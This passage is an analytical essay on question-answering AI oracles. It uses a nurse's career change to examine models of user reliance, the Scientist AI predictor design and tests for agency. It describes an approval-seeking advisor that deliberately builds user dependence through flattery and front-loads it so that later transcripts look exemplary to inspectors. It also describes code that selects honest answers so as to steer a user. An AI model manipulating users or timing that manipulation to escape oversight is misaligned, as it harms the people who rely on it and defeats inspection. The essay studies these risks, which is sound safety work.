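| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

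The advisor's incentive changes when a session goes from 15 to 16 rounds, but the harm at that point is tiny. In a 16-round session, the advisor sends one such message and reliance rises to 1%. Long relationships are more dangerous. If the nurse's oracle had worked like this, it would have spent her first 64 questions building reliance and answered the other 136 plainly, so an inspector who read only the last few months of her transcript would have found exemplary answers.

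The figures also depend heavily on the assumptions. With a discount of 0.90, building reliance is never worthwhile. With a discount of 0.99, it is worthwhile until reliance reaches about 0.90, after 229 rounds. If 5% of reliance faded each round, it would not be worthwhile even with a discount of 0.95. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot and its users.

Oberman also assumes, but does not show, that reliance raises approval. This is plausible and fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave a larger share of thumbs up to conversations in which they might be handing over their judgement. Without the extra approval, the advisor has no reason to build reliance at any discount rate, and a system designed without a reward for approval would lack this motive too. Oberman argues, against the usual picture of a passive oracle, that a system trained for approval has a goal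 even if all it does is talk.

### Power lost and a life already changed

If the nurse deletes the oracle after eight months, she can go back to checking everything herself, but she still lives in another city and has given up her old job. Oberman separates two losses: the guarantee she no longer has because of her reliance, and the change in her circumstances, which he calls displacement. He then subtracts a credit for whatever good the advisor does, so the total can come out in her favour.

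He considers two safeguards. One is a limit on reliance that the conversation can't change. For example, a hospital could make its doctors decide every third case before they see the AI's advice. The other is a reset that lowers reliance at regular intervals. A limit bounds the first loss, and a short enough reset removes the motive to build reliance, but neither undoes displacement.

Oberman shows why with a world that has a good state and a bad one, and no way back from the bad one. The advisor always pushes towards the bad state, and the limit holds the person's reliance at a fixed level. If that level is 5%, the chance that she is still in the good state falls by 5% each round, to about 49% after 14 rounds and under 1% after 100. Even with reliance held at 1%, a person who asked 200 questions would have only a 13% chance of still being in the good state. Resets fail for a similar reason,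 because every session carries some risk of an irreversible move.

Many of the nurse's steps were reversible until she resigned, so a limit on reliance would protect her better than it protects the person in this example. The limit's general guarantee is still weak. At a discount of 0.95, Oberman's formula for the most a person could lose is useful only if the limit is below 5%, and a limit that low would also block nearly all the good advice.

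A more practical flaw of resets is that wiping an assistant's memory doesn't remove the driver's habit of following it. The 15-round result depends on her reliance starting each session at zero, and Oberman accepts that a trusting user may start much higher.

His notion of displacement is also narrower than the change the outcome view measures. He counts only what a person has lost by the standards she held at the start. If the nurse's new life serves those standards better than her old one did, her move does not add to her displacement, but the outcome view would still count it in full.

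### Right answers build reliance too

In Oberman's model, the advisor builds reliance with flattery, and Oberman assumes that its plain answers build none. Yet the driver in his opening example stopped checking because the directions were right. His equation therefore leaves out the reliance that accurate answers build, which is the most important omission for an honest oracle.

He deliberately made reliance in the model independent of the quality of the advice, so that the guarantee holds however good or bad the advice is. But suppose that each correct answer turned 1% of the nurse's remaining headroom into reliance, as each flattering message does. After 200 correct answers, her reliance would be about 0.87. An oracle with no aim and no reward would then have raised her reliance much further than the approval-seeking advisor, which stops at 0.47 because it is penalized for building reliance.

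*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on whether accuracy works this way. Students discussed puzzles about physics, probability and logic with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each of five conversations. When the assistant was right every time, it persuaded students in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. When it was wrong every time, the share fell from 56% to 35%.

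The students could tell the two apart only because they saw the correct answers. In the comparison that Jones and colleagues emphasise, people with this feedback followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. People without it followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw mistakes.

That last finding suggests that the nurse may have trusted the oracle almost fully from the first evening and, because its answers were correct, never had a reason to stop. The finding doesn't fit a model in which reliance grows slowly from zero. The experiments covered only five short conversations with an assistant instructed to persuade, so they can't show what would happen over eight months. But they do show that the nurse's trust would be poor evidence of the oracle's accuracy wherever she couldn't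 check its answers. She could check its figures for rents against an advertisement, but she couldn't check its account of how nurses feel five years after retraining until five years had passed.

People may check advice less when they have asked for it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that 53% of responses closely copied the AI's text in a study where participants chose whether to get its advice, compared with 25% in a study where everyone received it. People who used generative AI more often in daily life also relied more on the advice, though they may use it more because they already trust it.

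If accuracy builds reliance, honesty doesn't prevent the growth that Oberman describes, but it limits what the reliance exposes someone to. His worst case allows the advisor to recommend anything. A system that could state only truths could not tell the driver that a closed bridge was open, so her true guarantee would be higher than 1 − reliance as long as the system stayed honest.

### A plan of one's own

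In the model, a person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. Oberman says he leaves out a third response, which is to use the advice to form a different plan. For example, a driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route she knows.

The nurse used nearly all of her answers this way. The answer to "What does retraining cost?" contains no instruction, so she had nothing to obey. She combined the cost with rents, pay and the state of her marriage, and made a plan that the oracle had never proposed. Her reliance in Oberman's sense could have been close to zero for the whole eight months, while her chance of staying in her job fell from 70% to 25%.

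In a supplement, Oberman considers a person who can also respond to what the messages say. She can guarantee at least as much as someone who ignores their content, so his figures overstate her loss. He leaves open whether what she can guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows. The supplement helps explain how much power she has, but the model still leaves out her change of plan.

A second kind of reliance might. The nurse weighed the answers but may not have checked whether they were true. If the oracle had started giving her false rents in the sixth month, she would have lost control of the information she was using, and her own careful reasoning would have led her to a bad plan. Most people depend on doctors, newspapers and maps in the same way, but they usually have several sources that can contradict one another, while the nurse may have had only one by the end.

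### Lost skill and changed wants

The driver also lost the ability to find her own way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. This may be because people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and again found an effect of GPS use, but the sample was very small.

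Randomised experiments give better evidence, and in some of them people received exactly what an honest oracle provides. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on 11 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated it.

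How people asked seems to matter a great deal. Those who said they had mostly used the AI to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. The groups had done equally well on a test at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues don't treat the difference as proof that asking for answers caused the drop.

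The effect also appears in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it.

Nobody has tested whether the same happens to the skill the nurse most needed, working out what to do with her life from incomplete information. The comparison may not hold, because fractions have right answers and her decision didn't. If it does, there is a gap in Oberman's accounts, as he acknowledges, because he always compares a person with what she could have done alone at the start. A driver who has forgotten the roads can do less alone than she once could, even if she stops listening to the assistant tomorrow. A reset would return her reliance to zero, but she still wouldn't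 know the roads.

Oberman also leaves changes in what people want for future work. He relates his model to three kinds of power that political scientists have described: getting someone to do what he otherwise would not, keeping options from being considered, and shaping what he wants so that he has no complaint. His model covers the first two. The nurse's case may involve the third, since over the months she may have come to care more about pay and sleep and less about her colleagues.

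### How the three views judge the driver

Under the consent view, the approval-seeking advisor is the most at fault. The driver asked for directions, and a message designed to make her depend on the assistant goes beyond that request even if every word in it is true. An oracle whose correct answers have the same effect gave her only what she asked for, so the question is whether she could have foreseen that she would forget the roads. Most drivers can foresee this, and many gladly accept the trade-off. The nurse had less warning, because few people have thought about what 200 good answers might do to their judgement, whereas people know that satnavs spoil their sense of direction.

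On the autonomy view, losing the route matters little if the driver doesn't mind. She has delegated it, as Theodore delegated his savings. But Theodore could dismiss his adviser, and growing reliance weakens the ability to do that. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied became distressed when the chatbot was unavailable and rejected any other support. It is hard to say they chose the arrangement afresh each day. The republican idea covers a case that the tests of Frankfurt and Christman miss, because a person could endorse her dependence, approve of how it arose, and still have no defence if the advice began to harm her.

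On the outcome view, the driver has been steered very little. She reaches the same places as before, perhaps a few minutes sooner. A republican would say that she has still lost freedom, because the advisor could have sent her anywhere. Both can be right, since being easy to steer is different from having been steered. The nurse may be the opposite case, with answers that changed her life a great deal but that she could still have rejected.

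She could find out how much of that independence remains by making a moderately important decision, such as where to live when her lease ends, without the oracle. If she manages it with some irritation, she has lost little more than convenience, but if she cannot begin, she has discovered a dependence that she could not have found in any transcript.

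## Scientist AI and the claim that a pure predictor is not an agent

Oberman's advisor made users rely on it because it was rewarded when they approved of its answers. An oracle whose training never rewarded any effect of its answers would have no such incentive. Supporters of this kind of design also claim that a purely predictive system is not an agent. If they are right, the nurse's oracle could not have controlled her move, because control requires an aim, but its answers could still have been the reason she moved.

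### Boxes and tools

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on how to control an oracle. Work in this tradition starts with a finished, very capable AI and looks for ways to contain it. But *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that isolating an AI offers little safety if its goals conflict with those of its users. Such an AI could still use its answers to pursue its own goals.

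In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but doesn't drive the car. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would also carry out the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of AI, replied that people can check a driving route but could not judge the plans of a far more capable planner.

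The nurse's case shows another weakness in the distinction. She carried out her plan herself, so if the only test is who acts, her oracle was a tool even if it had a strong preference for her to leave.

### Training a predictor to want nothing

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out such a wish through training. The central part of their Scientist AI design, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability, keeping no memory of earlier questions. If someone asks how likely a 41-year-old nurse is to finish a physiotherapy course, given her grades and savings, it might return 0.8.

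Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. This is the result of starting with a very wide range of possible explanations of the world, treating simpler ones as likelier, and then adjusting the probability of each according to how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. The starting assumptions and the data together determine a single answer to each question. That answer can be wrong about the world if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen.

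Ordinary language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people's goals, so they may pick up goals too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label most of the data with its source. Given the sentence "leaving nursing saved my life", the Predictor would learn that a particular person posted it on a particular date, rather than learn to continue it. It would have to estimate separately whether leaving had helped her.

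Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, even if the results are good. This rules out some rewards for accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts about the nurse would score well if she stayed on a ward where little changed. Under the proposed rule, developers may record what happened to her as ordinary data for a later version, but they may not use it to score the version that advised her.

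The rule applies to business decisions as well as to code. If a company kept whichever version led the most customers to renew their subscriptions, it would be selecting for consequences, even if its engineers had trained every version correctly.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker on a number line. It moves one step left or right each turn, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true because of the forecast. A predictor that wanted the marker at +10 would announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. It would therefore announce 75% at both +5 and −5. But left and right are mirror images here, and a predictor with no preference between them must satisfy this equation:

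Q(right, at *z*) = 1 − Q(right, at −*z*)

Here Q is the forecast and *z* is the marker's position. If the announced forecast is 75% at +5, it must be 25% at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. The predictor therefore can't bring the marker to +10 from every starting point.

This protection has limits. A predictor that always pulled the marker towards 0 would satisfy the equation, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require only that training itself not favour one side, and they don't expect a half-trained Predictor to satisfy the equation, since its errors may be lopsided. The method also needs a real symmetry. Staying on a ward and leaving it are not mirror images, so such a rule would do little to restrict an oracle's answers to the nurse.

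### Ten thousand mistakes in the same direction

Training is never perfect, so the Predictor will make mistakes. Even with no aim, it could in principle make exactly the mistakes that a malicious predictor would choose. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require so many such mistakes.

The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for risk. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve a dangerous reply at 100 points in each user's conversations, or 10,000 times in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

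Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. Real mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that underestimates the danger of one sleepless night will probably underestimate the next, so a single misunderstanding could produce thousands of errors. Their theorem does not assume independence:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, a predictor's settings are random. Among such predictors with about the same overall error, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The ban on rewarding consequences should keep C small, because nothing in training then favours dangerous predictors.

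The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either for a real system. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar levels of error, but a failed search would not prove that R is small.

In this design, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, and this gap matters more to the nurse than the previous one. Suppose the designers had counted leaving her job as a harm, and the guardrail blocked any answer that raised the odds of it by more than 5%. In the invented figures for the outcome view, the oracle raised her chance of leaving from 30% to 75%, which multiplies the odds by seven, from 3:7 to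 3:1. If all 200 answers raised the odds by the same percentage, each would raise them by about 1%, and the guardrail would release every one.

The remedy would be a risk budget for the whole series, with each answer using a little of it. Bengio and colleagues suggest this but leave the details to later work. The budget would also require something outside the Predictor to track the total, since the Predictor keeps no record of its earlier answers to her.

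### What falls outside the guarantee

The safety argument covers only dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden aims. It excludes people who misuse honest answers, mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and agentic systems that someone builds around the Predictor. It also assumes that nobody chose the data to produce particular answers.

For the nurse, the exclusion of honest mistakes matters most. Suppose nurses who are happy to have left write about it online, while those who regret it mostly keep quiet. The Predictor may then overestimate how well leaving turns out. Labelling each post with its source would help the Predictor infer who writes such posts and why, but it can't supply the posts that nobody wrote. The error would bias the answers in the same direction for every nurse who asked, as a hidden aim might. Yet the theorem would not count it as a failure, because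 even the ideal answer based on those data would share the error.

The design is also still largely a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what data labelling should achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also would not start from an ordinary pre-trained language model. Developers have trained many of today's chatbots partly on human approval, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

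### A test for agency

Whether a predictor is an agent depends on the definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This definition has the advantage of suggesting an experiment. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit meets it, because the firm will change its prices if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it won't grow if the pipe gets wider.

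Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slides into the opposite one. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left to end up on the right.

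The experiment also has to show that the mouse adapts because of the effects of its choice. If its choice no longer affected where it went, moving the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently. A thermometer's reading also changes with the weather, but it would do so even if the reading affected nothing, so a thermometer is not an agent.

A thermostat fails this test, although it is a standard case of control under the engineers' definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a trained AI whose settings no longer change usually fails the test, while the process that trained it passes.

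Fixed settings therefore aren't enough to show that an oracle isn't steering people, and it is better to ask whether training would have produced different answers if those answers had affected people differently.

### Three advisors for the nurse

Suppose the nurse could have had any of three advisors. The first was trained as Bengio and colleagues propose and reports probabilities. The second seeks her approval. The third wants her to move to another city, perhaps because a hospital there paid for it.

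We can test the advisors by imagining a world where facts about burnout make nurses more determined to stay instead of less. The developers retrain each advisor in that world, and the nurse asks the same questions about rents, pay and symptoms.

| Advisor | What changes in its answers | Agent? | Influence on where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports probabilities | Nothing | No | 0.45 |
| Seeks approval | Only what affects her ratings | Yes, aiming at approval | 0.10 |
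| Wants her to move | It plays down burnout and emphasises pay | Yes, aiming at the move | 0.25 |

The influence figures are invented and use the earlier scale, on which the nurse's oracle scored 0.45. The approval-seeker might score low because it encourages whatever she is already doing, and the third advisor might score low because she notices it pushing her and discounts what it tells her. The order could be reversed if the nurse were more gullible. The test for agency doesn't use the last column, so an advisor can have the greatest influence of the three and still not be an agent.

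A test result for Huntington's disease, for example, has no aim, and it would be the same whatever the patient planned to do about it. Yet people who received bad news were much less likely to later have a pregnancy than those who received good news.

The approval-seeker's developers might try to make it safe by training it on simulated nurses, so that it would gain nothing from changing a real one. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar proposal for systems that recommend online content. Such a system would aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, which should remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. They show that if developers built the model from past users' clicks, its predictions already reflect how content changes people, and the system may still learn to influence users in a goal-directed way. Simulated nurses based on records of real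 ones would create the same problem.

The verdict on the advisor that reports probabilities is also less clear when the nurse asks about her own future. If she asks whether she will still be in her job next year, the true answer may depend on how she reacts to the forecast. An honest forecast would then change if her reactions changed, but only if she was going to read it, which is the same pattern that marked the mouse as an agent.

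Kenton and colleagues analyse a common AI design with the same feature. A "critic" predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is to match its predictions to the reward that follows, but it still counts as an agent because its predictions help determine that reward. A predictor that aims only at accuracy can therefore still be an agent if its score depends on events that its own predictions influenced.

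The Scientist AI design avoids this because the Predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible forecast, and separate code selects the forecast to release. The estimates would be the same whichever forecast the nurse actually read, so any aim behind the selection comes from that code and the people who wrote it.

### Is answering a way of acting?

Other researchers describe question-answering systems as agents. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* models an oracle as an agent that can act only by displaying text on a screen. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues for Scientist AI, grants that one may view an oracle as an agent that affects the world through its users. The nurse's oracle fits both descriptions, since its answer about burnout in the third month affected what she asked afterwards.

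These descriptions concern how the oracle interacts with the world. It sends out text, the world changes, and new questions come back. By that standard, a speaking clock is a very limited agent. Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether the system produces its outputs because of what they will bring about. The oracle can be an agent in the first sense without being one in the second.

The first sense still matters for safety because it shows that an oracle already has the means to pursue an aim. A developer who later trained it for approval would not need to give it access to a bank account or a robot arm, because it could pursue an aim through its answers alone.

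*Computing with Agentic Oracles (2026)* uses a third standard, under which an oracle is agentic if it has access to an environment, such as files or the web, or pursues a goal by itself. An oracle that breaks a question into parts, checks its partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop would qualify even without internet access. But its goal comes from the question. If the nurse asks for the cheapest way to retrain, its goal is to find the cheapest course, and it may have no goal for the nurse herself.

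In online debates about oracles, people have asked whether an oracle becomes an agent when someone follows its plans exactly. One reply is that its answers don't depend on what anyone does with them. That is a good reply when it is true, and it is close to the condition that Kenton and colleagues test.

Plans are a harder case than facts. If the nurse asks how to become a physiotherapist within three years, the oracle has to search for steps that would get her there, and it would suggest different steps if universities changed their entry requirements. Yet it would give her the same plan even if it expected her not to follow it. The oracle isn't trying to make her a physiotherapist, but its plan is already directed at that result, and someone only has to be willing to follow it.

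### The oracle and its user as one agent

Kenton and colleagues note that what counts as an agent depends on which variables one includes. If one includes every variable, the actor and the critic are two agents. If one leaves out the critic's predictions and includes only the actions and their results, there is a single agent trying to obtain reward.

The oracle and the nurse can be described as one agent in the same way. If rents rose sharply in the city she was considering, the oracle would report it and she would look elsewhere, so the pair adapts to changes in what its actions would achieve. But the nurse would also pass this test with a railway timetable, or by herself, so the fact that the pair is an agent is no evidence that the oracle steered her.

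Asking where the pair's aim comes from is more informative. The nurse wanted interesting work. If wanting security instead would have led the pair somewhere else, then she supplied the aim and the oracle helped her pursue it. The Claude users who kept coming back for the next instruction were more like the actor, which does whatever the critic rates highest. In such a pair, the adviser's ranking of what matters can become the pair's aim, even if nobody intended it to.

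Software can do the choosing instead of the user. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical ideal of machine intelligence that consists of a very general predictor with planning added, and cites research suggesting that the predictor could provide most of the capability. The part that turns a predictor into an agent may therefore be quite small.

For example, suppose a hospital that wants to recruit the nurse has access to an honest Predictor. Whenever she asks a question, the hospital's program drafts 20 true answers, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely she would be to leave her job after reading each one, and shows her the answer with the highest probability. Over 200 questions, the Predictor would give 4,000 honest probabilities without having an aim, but the system advising the nurse would have the aim of getting her to leave her job.

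Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even when its Predictor is not. They require that people be able to audit the surrounding code, and such an audit would reveal the hospital's criterion. But the nurse sees only the answers, so she would have no way to know that an audit was needed.

### What the phrase "information-only" can support

An oracle that only answers questions may still have an aim of its own. The advisor that aimed to get the nurse to move also only answered questions, so describing an oracle as information-only doesn't show that it has no aim, though companies might use the description to suggest this. Evidence about training is much more relevant. If developers could show that no reward, choice of version or surrounding program ever depended on what users did with the answers, they would have a strong case that the oracle had no aim for the nurse's life.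 Without such an aim, it could not have controlled her move under the definition of control used here.

A system without aims can still have a great deal of influence, so the phrase doesn't support the further suggestion that the oracle has little. If Bengio and colleagues are right, the training that removes the system's aims would also make its answers more accurate, and people have good reason to act on accurate answers.

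A predictor without aims does not relieve its makers of responsibility, because it leaves more of the decisions to people. Someone has to choose the data, define which outcomes count as harmful and set the level of risk at which the system withholds an answer. Bengio and colleagues treat the last two as human value judgements. Their guardrail is also cautious only if withholding an answer is safer than giving one. That may be true when the nurse asks about rents, but silence could be dangerous if she asks about chest pain.

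The makers also decide who can ask. Mattsson and colleagues show why this matters with a simple game. A treasure lies in one of two places, and two people each choose one place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that person keeps the whole treasure. Otherwise they share it equally. Without advice, each can expect half of its value. If an oracle tells one of them where it is, that person can expect three quarters and the other a quarter. If the oracle tells both, each can again expect half.

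The nurse and her husband would be in a similar position if they were dividing their property in a divorce and only she could afford the oracle. Its answers about divorce law would be true, and it would have no preference between them. But the company that set the price would have helped decide who had the advantage.
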